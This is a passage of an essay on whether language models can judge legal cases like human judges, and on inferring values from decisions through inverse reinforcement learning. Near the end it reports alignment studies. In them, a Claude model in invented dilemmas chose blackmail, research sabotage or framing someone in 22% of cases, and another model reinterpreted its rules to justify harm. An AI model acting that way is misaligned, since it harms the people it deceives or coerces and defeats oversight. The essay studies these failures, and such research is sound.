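Differences between companies' models also point to later training. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five AI systems on a classic question in contract law, whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic probably train their models on much of the same legal text, so the text is unlikely to explain a gap of 96 percentage points. However, the models were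 advising a client rather than judging a case, and the companies may differ in other ways too.

Both causes probably contribute. The cleanest test would be to give the war-crimes appeal to the same model before and after its later training, but outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released the earlier version. The answer matters in practice because a company can change its instructions to annotators within weeks, but nobody can add the missing motives to a century of opinions.

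### Legal error or equity

Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges depends on what the judges were doing when they spared Horvat. On one view, they made a legal error, because the appeal was about what the offence requires, and a general's regret after a war cannot change that. None of the judges offered his regret as a reason, so their decisions seem to fail Hart's test of a defensible ground.

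Posner and Saran lean towards the other view. They argue that if experienced judges are better at their job than law students, a model that decides like a student lacks something that judges acquire, perhaps the ability to see when a precedent would produce an unjust result. The experiment's design gives this reading some support, because judges could only convict or acquit. A judge who thought 27 years too harsh for a repentant man could help him only by acquitting him.

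It is hard to choose between these views because, in the case file, Horvat differed from Vuković in more than his remorse. He was a Croat, and he had met NATO officials to coordinate the enforcement of a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. Something about the defendant affected the American judges' decisions, but the experiment cannot show whether they were being merciful to a man who was sorry or favouring an ally over an adversary. The car accident case showed no sympathy effect, which is another reason to doubt that judges have a general capacity for equity that models lack.

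Other experiments vary facts that would be better grounds for leniency. Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie found that judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt when the debtor had spent the money on caring for a sick relative rather than on a spring-break trip. A judge who breaks the law by cancelling the debt for that reason may still be wrong, but she could state the reason in open court. In *AI and the Law*, Katz describes a study of contracts in which people sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared the loss, when the other party faced genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and its answers presented strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct.

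### Sentencing, where leniency is lawful

Judges must consider a defendant's background at sentencing, as a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out. A model that ignored the defendant's circumstances would therefore be making a legal error, which makes sentencing a fairer test of whether models can be merciful.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The paper uses this average as a cautious substitute for the unknown correct sentence, and suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

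Any model that stays near the middle scores well on this measure. In the invented court with the carers, a model that always recommended the average sentence of 16.8 months would get a perfect score, while the judges would miss that average by a mean of 8.6 months. But if 6 months is the right sentence for a carer, the model's recommendation is always too long, and it still scores better than the four judges in ten who chose the right sentence.

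*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) finds a strong correlation in real cases between the sentences models predicted and those courts imposed. The models' overall severity was also close to the courts'. Most of such a correlation could come from agreement about which crimes are worse, so the correlation could be high even if the models missed every act of mercy in the data.

Models may be less open than people to some improper influences. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for halo effects, in which an attractive quality such as prestige influences the whole judgment, and for a similar effect when a victim seems virtuous. The models did modestly better than human benchmarks, but they varied too much for the paper to recommend them to courts.

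Language models' steadier sentences and weaker halo effects are advantages, but they don't show whether a model would give a shorter sentence to a defendant who is nursing a dying parent. A researcher could test this by giving judges and models pairs of case files that differ only in that detail. If the models shortened the carer's sentence, a third version in which a sister could take over the nursing would help show whether they were responding to the parent's suffering or the defendant's.

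### Models trained on recorded judgments

Engineers can also train a model on what courts decided, which should teach it habits that judges don't mention in their reasons. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) did this with 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists facts that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them. Judges chose the mother in 67.3% of the rulings, the father in 22.3% and shared residence in the rest.

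Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from each ruling and then trained simpler models to predict the outcome. Some learned from a single judge's rulings, and one learned from the pooled rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model, which had 20 to 100 times as many training examples. (F1 combines how often a model's predictions of an outcome are right with the share of that outcome's instances it finds.) Models trained on one judge's rulings did not predict other judges' rulings well.

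These results suggest that each judge has a consistent way of deciding, which is obscured when the rulings of different judges are pooled. They are weaker evidence that two judges would disagree about the same family. Fathers won 16.3% of the rulings in Paris and 25.5% in Caen, but the families who appealed in the two cities may have differed. Zambrano thought it impractical to give judges identical files, although Spamann and his colleagues have done so several times.

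The models also had an advantage that no real forecaster has, because their facts came from the text of the ruling, which a judge writes after deciding the case. A judge who has decided for the mother may describe the father's long working hours in detail and mention the mother's only briefly. The model would then be predicting the decision partly from the judge's justification for it.

Before training, Zambrano removed 966 rulings, nearly 5% of the original data, because their outcomes did not fit the three categories of mother, father and shared residence. If a judge had devised an arrangement to suit one particular child, that ruling was probably among those removed, and even a perfect model of the judge's remaining rulings could not propose the arrangement.

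*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested the fairness of language models in judicial decisions and found that bias was strongest for demographic facts. Models that predicted outcomes more accurately, and so imitated judges more closely, tended to be more biased, while less consistent models tended to be less biased. The first pattern is what one would expect from Fisher and Kadane's argument about biased sentencing records. The second may be partly an illusion, because random variation in a model's answers makes a steady bias harder to detect.

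### Whether agreement means accuracy

Models that give the same answer to a legal question may not be equivalent to a panel of independent experts. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies for the legally reasonable amount of 25 different things, to measure how far the models agree. About half of a group of 500 people answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount instead.

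The models' answers usually fell within the human range but clustered more tightly. For example, nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home. On a few questions, including how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models differed more than people did. Where the typical model and human answers differed, Patel and colleagues thought the models tended to favour governments and companies.

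| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

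Some of this may reflect recall of written law more than a political leaning. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. If models repeat such figures, they agree because they draw on a shared source. Across all the questions, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated.

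Models can be both consistent and biased in criminal cases too. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which three models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less in their verdicts than human jurors and required more evidence to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

Testing whether agreement means accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term in real contracts and asked people and language models to work out what the parties had agreed. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. Different models repeatedly gave the same answer, which was usually correct in this test.

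The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still did better than every human group on the unusual deals. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the contract's wording. Those expectations help with most contracts but mislead when the parties departed from custom, so if a court consulted five similar models about an unusual contract, all five might make the same mistake.

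When the law leaves a question open, there may be no mistake to detect. Posner said in his lecture that in close cases "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Human judges who disagree give appeal courts competing arguments to consider, whereas a single model used in every court would settle all close cases the same way.

### Model answers as evidence of what the law means

Some judges already consult models about the meaning of words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy. Models learn from the writing of millions of people, so their answers might show how ordinary people use a word and leave less to the judge's own preferences.

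Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject this use of models. They argue that a judge still exercises discretion when she infers ordinary meaning from a model's output, and that applying a legal term also involves deciding what ought to follow from it, which no survey of usage can settle. They add that even a perfect record of how people talk would lack democratic authority, because nobody voted for it.

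Arbel and Hoffman's experiment answers part of this objection for contracts. The two parties agreed on the hidden term, so a model's guess can be right or wrong, and a judge who wants to know what they intended has good reason to consider the guess. The objection is much stronger for public standards such as reasonableness, which have no hidden text to recover. If a judge used models to learn how long ordinary people think the government may reasonably detain an immigrant, the typical answer would be 90 days. People in Patel and colleagues' survey typically said 10 days.

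## Inferring the values behind decisions

A model can match what judges decide without showing what they were trying to achieve. Value learning tries to infer those goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that predicts she will smoke tomorrow is accurate, but a machine that concluded she values smoking and helped her smoke more would serve her badly.

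A judge's leniency may reflect the judge's values, like a smoker's wish to quit, or go against them, like the smoking itself. To tell which, a researcher needs a theory of how people's decisions go wrong.

### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and a program learns which actions earn the most of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes actions and infers the reward, meaning the goals that would make those actions sensible. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes using the method to imitate an expert better from using it to find out what someone wants. Whether the inferred goals are the person's real ones matters a great deal for the second use but not for the first.

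Nobody acts perfectly on their goals, so the researcher also has to assume something about how people err. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is how well that option serves her values, including its expected later consequences. The sum in the denominator runs over every available option b, so the probabilities add up to 1. β is how reliably she picks the option that serves her values best. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

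With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to rate chatbots, and β sets the scale. If sentencing a carer to 6 months instead of 24 serves a judge's values better by 1 unit, she chooses 6 months 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

To infer her values, the researcher solves the formula in reverse. If she gives 6 months to eight carers in ten and 24 months to the other two, then β times the difference in value between the two options must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The difference could be 1.39 if β is 1, or 13.9 if β is 0.1, but either way she prefers 6 months. The two 24-month decisions count as slips, and a machine acting on her inferred values would give all ten carers 6 months.

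The formula therefore goes further than imitation, because it also identifies which of her decisions were mistakes. But it assumes that her mistakes don't consistently lean one way. If something regularly pushes her towards leniency against her better judgment, the values inferred from the formula will include that extra leniency.

### Why decisions cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a researcher could infer about a person's values without assuming anything about how people err. They modeled a person as a reward function, which represents her values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. They also assumed that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more decisions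 could not help.

Their first result is that any behaviour is consistent with any set of values. The one-line proof is that, whatever values the researcher picks, there is a planner that ignores them and produces exactly the observed actions.

A hypothetical judge sentences every carer to 6 months and everyone else to 24. All the interpretations below fit every sentence she has passed or will pass.

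| What she values | How she turns her values into sentences | What a better judge with her values would give carers |
|---|---|---|
| Mercy towards carers | She acts on it reliably | 6 months |
| The same sentence for the same offence | Sympathy overrides her values when she meets a carer | 24 months |
| Passing exactly the sentences she passes | She always does what she values most | 6 months |
| Nothing | Habit produces these sentences whatever her values are | Any sentence would do |
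| Keeping carers in prison | She always does the opposite of what she values | 24 months |

Lawyers would argue about the first two readings. If the first is right, the judge sees something that her stricter colleagues miss, and a machine that served her values would look for other defendants in the same position, including those whose lawyers forgot to mention a dying parent. If the second is right, she knows that equal offences deserve equal sentences but cannot bring herself to act on it, and a machine that served her values would correct her. Watching her sentence a thousand more carers would not show which reading is right, because both predict that she would give each of them 6 months.

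The last three readings look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't dismiss them by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any reading that fits must generate the judge's decisions, so a few extra lines turn its program into one that prints them. No reading that fits can therefore be much simpler than the decisions. The third and fourth readings consist of little more than the decisions, with a line added to call them her values or her habit, so they are about as simple as a reading can be.

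A sensible reading has to contain more, because it must specify when sympathy sways the judge, how strongly, and which of her sentences she would have passed without it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring. In one experiment, irrelevant digits affected what people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Anyone separating those people's values from their errors would have to specify the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that sensible readings are always more complex, so they offer it as a conjecture with several supporting arguments. The fifth reading's simplicity doesn't depend on that conjecture, because reversing both the values and the planner of the first reading adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

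These results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible reading is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that no ordinary language is like this. That seems right, because designing such a language would require already knowing the sensible reading.

People infer one another's values every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake, that did not come from observation alone. They compare their result with Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

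The theorem still matters in practice, even though every researcher assumes something and weak assumptions rule out the last three readings. Nearly everyone will agree that judges do not systematically do the opposite of what they want. Choosing between the first two readings is harder because it requires an assumption about whether a judge moved by a defendant's situation is responding to a good reason or giving in to a feeling, and Tasioulas, Duff and Murphy disagree about almost exactly that.

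### Specifying the errors in advance

Evans and his colleagues dealt with the problem by listing the likely errors before looking at anyone's choices. One was false belief, such as not knowing that a restaurant has closed. Another was the pull of immediate rewards. A common model of this pull divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. By this formula, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so people take the $100. When the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so people plan to wait for the $110, but they switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

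Evans and colleagues applied this to people walking to lunch. One person set off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passed a doughnut shop and went in. Another took a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. In a third example, one person made three trips, choosing doughnuts on two and taking the longer route to the café on the other. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour made sense if she was avoiding temptation.

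When 50 people saw the same three trips, a bare majority (54%) also thought she preferred the café. Agreement with human observers was the only available measure of success. That measure is reasonable for choices about lunch, because observers share most of their assumptions about temptation, but it is poor for decisions about mercy because observers don't share most of their assumptions about that.

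The detour suggests looking at what judges do before they pass sentence, which sentencing records leave out. A judge who thinks sympathy leads her astray might ask the clerk to remove family details from a file before she reads it, or settle on a sentence before the defendant speaks. One who thinks those details matter might adjourn the hearing to get a doctor's report on the parent. Even if both judges gave carers the same average sentence, an ordinary observer would have good grounds for telling them apart by these earlier actions.

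Errors can even make values easier to infer if the researcher knows what kind of errors they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beside a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants. Similarly, a judge bound by strict guidelines who expects an appeal court to overturn any lenient sentence will give 24 months whatever she thinks of carers. If she is too optimistic that a lenient sentence would survive an appeal, she may give 6 months, suggesting that she favours leniency for carers.

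### Learning the errors from data

A list of errors will always be incomplete, so researchers have tried to learn the errors along with the values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned how an agent turned rewards into moves, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards from the moves.

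The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, averaged over all the agents.

| What the researchers assumed about errors | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent makes none | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The agent errs in the same way on these tasks as on others where its goals are known | 89.5% |
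| The agent is close to rational, and its errors can be learned along with its goals | 86.4% |
| Nothing, with errors and goals learned together | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. With no starting assumption, the network learned combinations of goals and errors that fitted the moves but had almost nothing to do with the real goals. Yet it was the best at predicting what agents would do. When the researchers rearranged the grid's walls, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming the agent was close to rational. Choosing between these two methods by how well they predicted decisions would have meant picking the one that learned almost nothing about values.

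The results in the first row varied widely between agents. Assuming that agents make no errors worked well for most agents that made no random errors, but it recovered only 8.5% of the reward when an otherwise perfect planner sometimes moved at random. Treating noise as intention can therefore lead to very poor results, and reading a purpose into every sentence a judge imposes carries the same risk.

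Shah and colleagues found their results disappointing. Learning the errors helped, but the network planned only approximately. For an agent that planned perfectly, replacing the network with exact calculations raised the share of reward from about 87% to 98%. Networks have improved a lot since 2019, so this loss would probably be smaller now. Better networks would not fix the failure in the last row, which comes from a lack of assumptions.

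Both successful methods make assumptions that cause problems when applied to judges. Assuming that a judge is nearly rational favours the interpretation of her decisions that attributes the fewest errors to her. For the judge who always spares carers, that interpretation is that she values mercy. But if another judge always adds six months for Black defendants, the same assumption implies that she values the extra six months, and a machine acting on her inferred values would add them every time. She may want those longer sentences, in which case the researcher has identified her values correctly, but someone still has to refuse to act on them.

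Learning a judge's errors where her goals are known looks more promising. The law fixes the aim of a bail decision, so a researcher could learn how a judge misjudges risk at bail hearings, then allow for the same mistakes when inferring her values from her sentences. This works only if she errs in the same way in both settings. Shah and his colleagues call their version of this assumption strong even for similar tasks, because people have different habits for different kinds of problem. Sympathy may affect her differently at sentencing, where she is deciding how much someone should suffer.

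### When the theory of errors is slightly wrong

Every theory of human error is wrong to some degree, so it matters how much a small mistake in the theory distorts the result. Skalse and Abate studied this mathematically. If people were noisily rational, a learner with enough data would rank all possible courses of action as they would. But small departures from the assumed theory can produce very large errors in the inferred values. So can some errors in the theory's settings, such as how heavily a person discounts the future.

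For example, suppose a judge in the invented court slightly prefers uniform sentences, and without sympathy would give 6 months to 45% of carers. Sympathy raises that to 55%, so it changes the outcome in only one case in ten. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers 6 months, because she chooses it more often than not. A machine acting on this conclusion would give every carer 6 months, although her real values favor giving them all 24.

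How much she would object depends on β. If she is a steady judge, a 45% rate means she barely prefers uniformity and would hardly mind the mistake. If she is erratic, she could care a great deal about uniformity and still have the same rate. We can't tell which is true from her choices alone, because we can infer only β multiplied by the difference in value.

Skalse and Abate's result shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does with real people. They also cite earlier work by Freedman and colleagues on mistakes about which options a person had. Such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, a learner that overlooked the binding federal guidelines would infer that a judge who sentenced a carer to 21 months had considered a more lenient sentence and rejected it.

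### Evidence beyond the decisions

Decisions alone don't settle the question, so a value learner needs other evidence, the simplest being repeated judgments of the same case. If a judge gives the same carer 6 months on four occasions out of ten, the researcher can check whether those four have anything in common. If they all fell on days with short court lists, hurry is probably affecting her sentences, and few judges would defend that. But repetition doesn't help with a judge who gives 6 months all ten times, because her consistency could come from either mercy or weakness.

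Asking the judge to reconsider can help distinguish these two explanations. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that she gave the 6-month sentence because she values mercy or because sympathy swayed her. A month later, the researcher asks her to reconsider it in private, away from the defendant. Suppose a judge who values mercy would stand by the sentence 80% of the time, and one who was merely swayed would do so 30% of the time. If she stands by it, the probability that she values mercy rises from 50% to 73% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)).

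The calculation depends on the 80% and 30% figures, which are assumptions about how people err. Using them means assuming that calm reflection is a better guide to the judge's values than the hearing was. That is plausible, but someone who believes that meeting a defendant helps a judge understand what prison would do to him could reasonably assume the opposite.

How people are led to reconsider a judgment also affects what they conclude. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known puzzle about gambling. People disagreed, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. In other research, changing the order of the questions altered what people said about their values. A judge who reconsiders after talking to a strict colleague may therefore reach a different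 conclusion from one who has talked to a lenient colleague. Hearing both would be fairer, though the order could still matter.

Appeals add the views of other judges, who usually work from documents and never meet the defendant. If they consider leniency towards carers afresh and uphold it, the sight of a tearful defendant probably doesn't explain the leniency. If they overturn it, the trial judge may have been swayed by that sight, or the appeal judges may have missed something that was plain in the courtroom. But appeal courts often defer to the trial judge, so upholding a sentence need not mean agreeing with it. Lawyers also choose which sentences to challenge, so the sentences that reach appeal are not typical.

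A judge's stated reasons are the most direct evidence of her values, and a researcher can test them against later cases, such as one in which a defendant who is a carer has a sister who could take over the nursing. If the judge's later sentences match her explanation, the researcher has some reason to believe it. In Philadelphia in the 1970s, most written reasons for departing from the guidelines seemed legitimate, but a judge with other motives would also choose to write down legitimate reasons.

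The reasons people give for a decision may be rationalizations, constructed afterward to justify it. Participants in Wu's experiment defended answers they had just rejected, and Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote about precedent and policy in a case where the defendant's identity seemed to decide the result. A value learner that treated such explanations as accurate would attribute to people values that had played no part in their choices.

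A rationalization can still be useful. Hart's test of discretion is whether the decision can be defended by a principle, and one the judge thought of only afterwards may be enough. Once she has stated it publicly, lawyers can quote it to her in the next case. If she then follows it, it begins to govern her sentences even though it did not produce the first one. Researchers should distrust her explanation as an account of why she spared the first carer, but they have good reason to use it to learn which rule she is willing to be held to.

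### Training on reasons

Engineers who train language models face the same ambiguity, because examples of good behaviour rarely show why it is good. They can supply the reasons instead of inferring them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with two copies of a small language model. They first trained one copy on documents saying that it liked certain cheeses because they were affordable, and the other on documents saying that it liked them because they were American. They then trained both on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

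The first copy later preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The examples fitted both explanations, just as the judge's sentences fitted both mercy and sympathy. The documents determined which explanation each model applied to new subjects. Two models trained on the carers' court could presumably diverge in the same way if one model's documents described leniency towards carers as wise and the other's described it as a lapse.

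Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules for a model's behaviour. After training on bare rules, one model reinterpreted its rules to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. The order was the same for a second model, but the rates were lower. This supports Aristotle's view that people who know a rule's purpose apply it better in cases its writers did not foresee.

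In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on reasons in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In invented dilemmas, the model took the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant facing similar temptations did the right thing lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted acceptably in both sets, so examples of good actions alone were evidently not enough.

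In the most efficient examples, a person with an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. These examples did not resemble the test at all, yet three million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on it. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. The result depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

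These results are good evidence that explanations help a model apply what it has learned to new cases, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves cause the improvement. Rewriting an answer can improve its tone, care and thoroughness as well as its reasoning, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. Their tests also involved clear wrongs like blackmail. They did not test whether a model could learn when to be merciful, a question on which thoughtful people disagree and so would write different explanations.

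OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests of conversation and independent work, where the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The findings may not conflict, since the studies used different models and documents, and Li and her colleagues got their best results by combining documents with examples. Still, they suggest that training on documents about good values does not reliably instil those values on its own.

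In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says on behalf of the Anthropic group that studies the inner workings of models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, from the same company, which had good reason to hope that the method had solved the problem.

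Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to why they act. His group is therefore developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which would provide evidence that nobody has for judges. Until these methods are reliable, people will have to check a model's moving explanation for sparing a carer as they would check a judge's, by changing the facts it relies on and seeing whether the decision changes.
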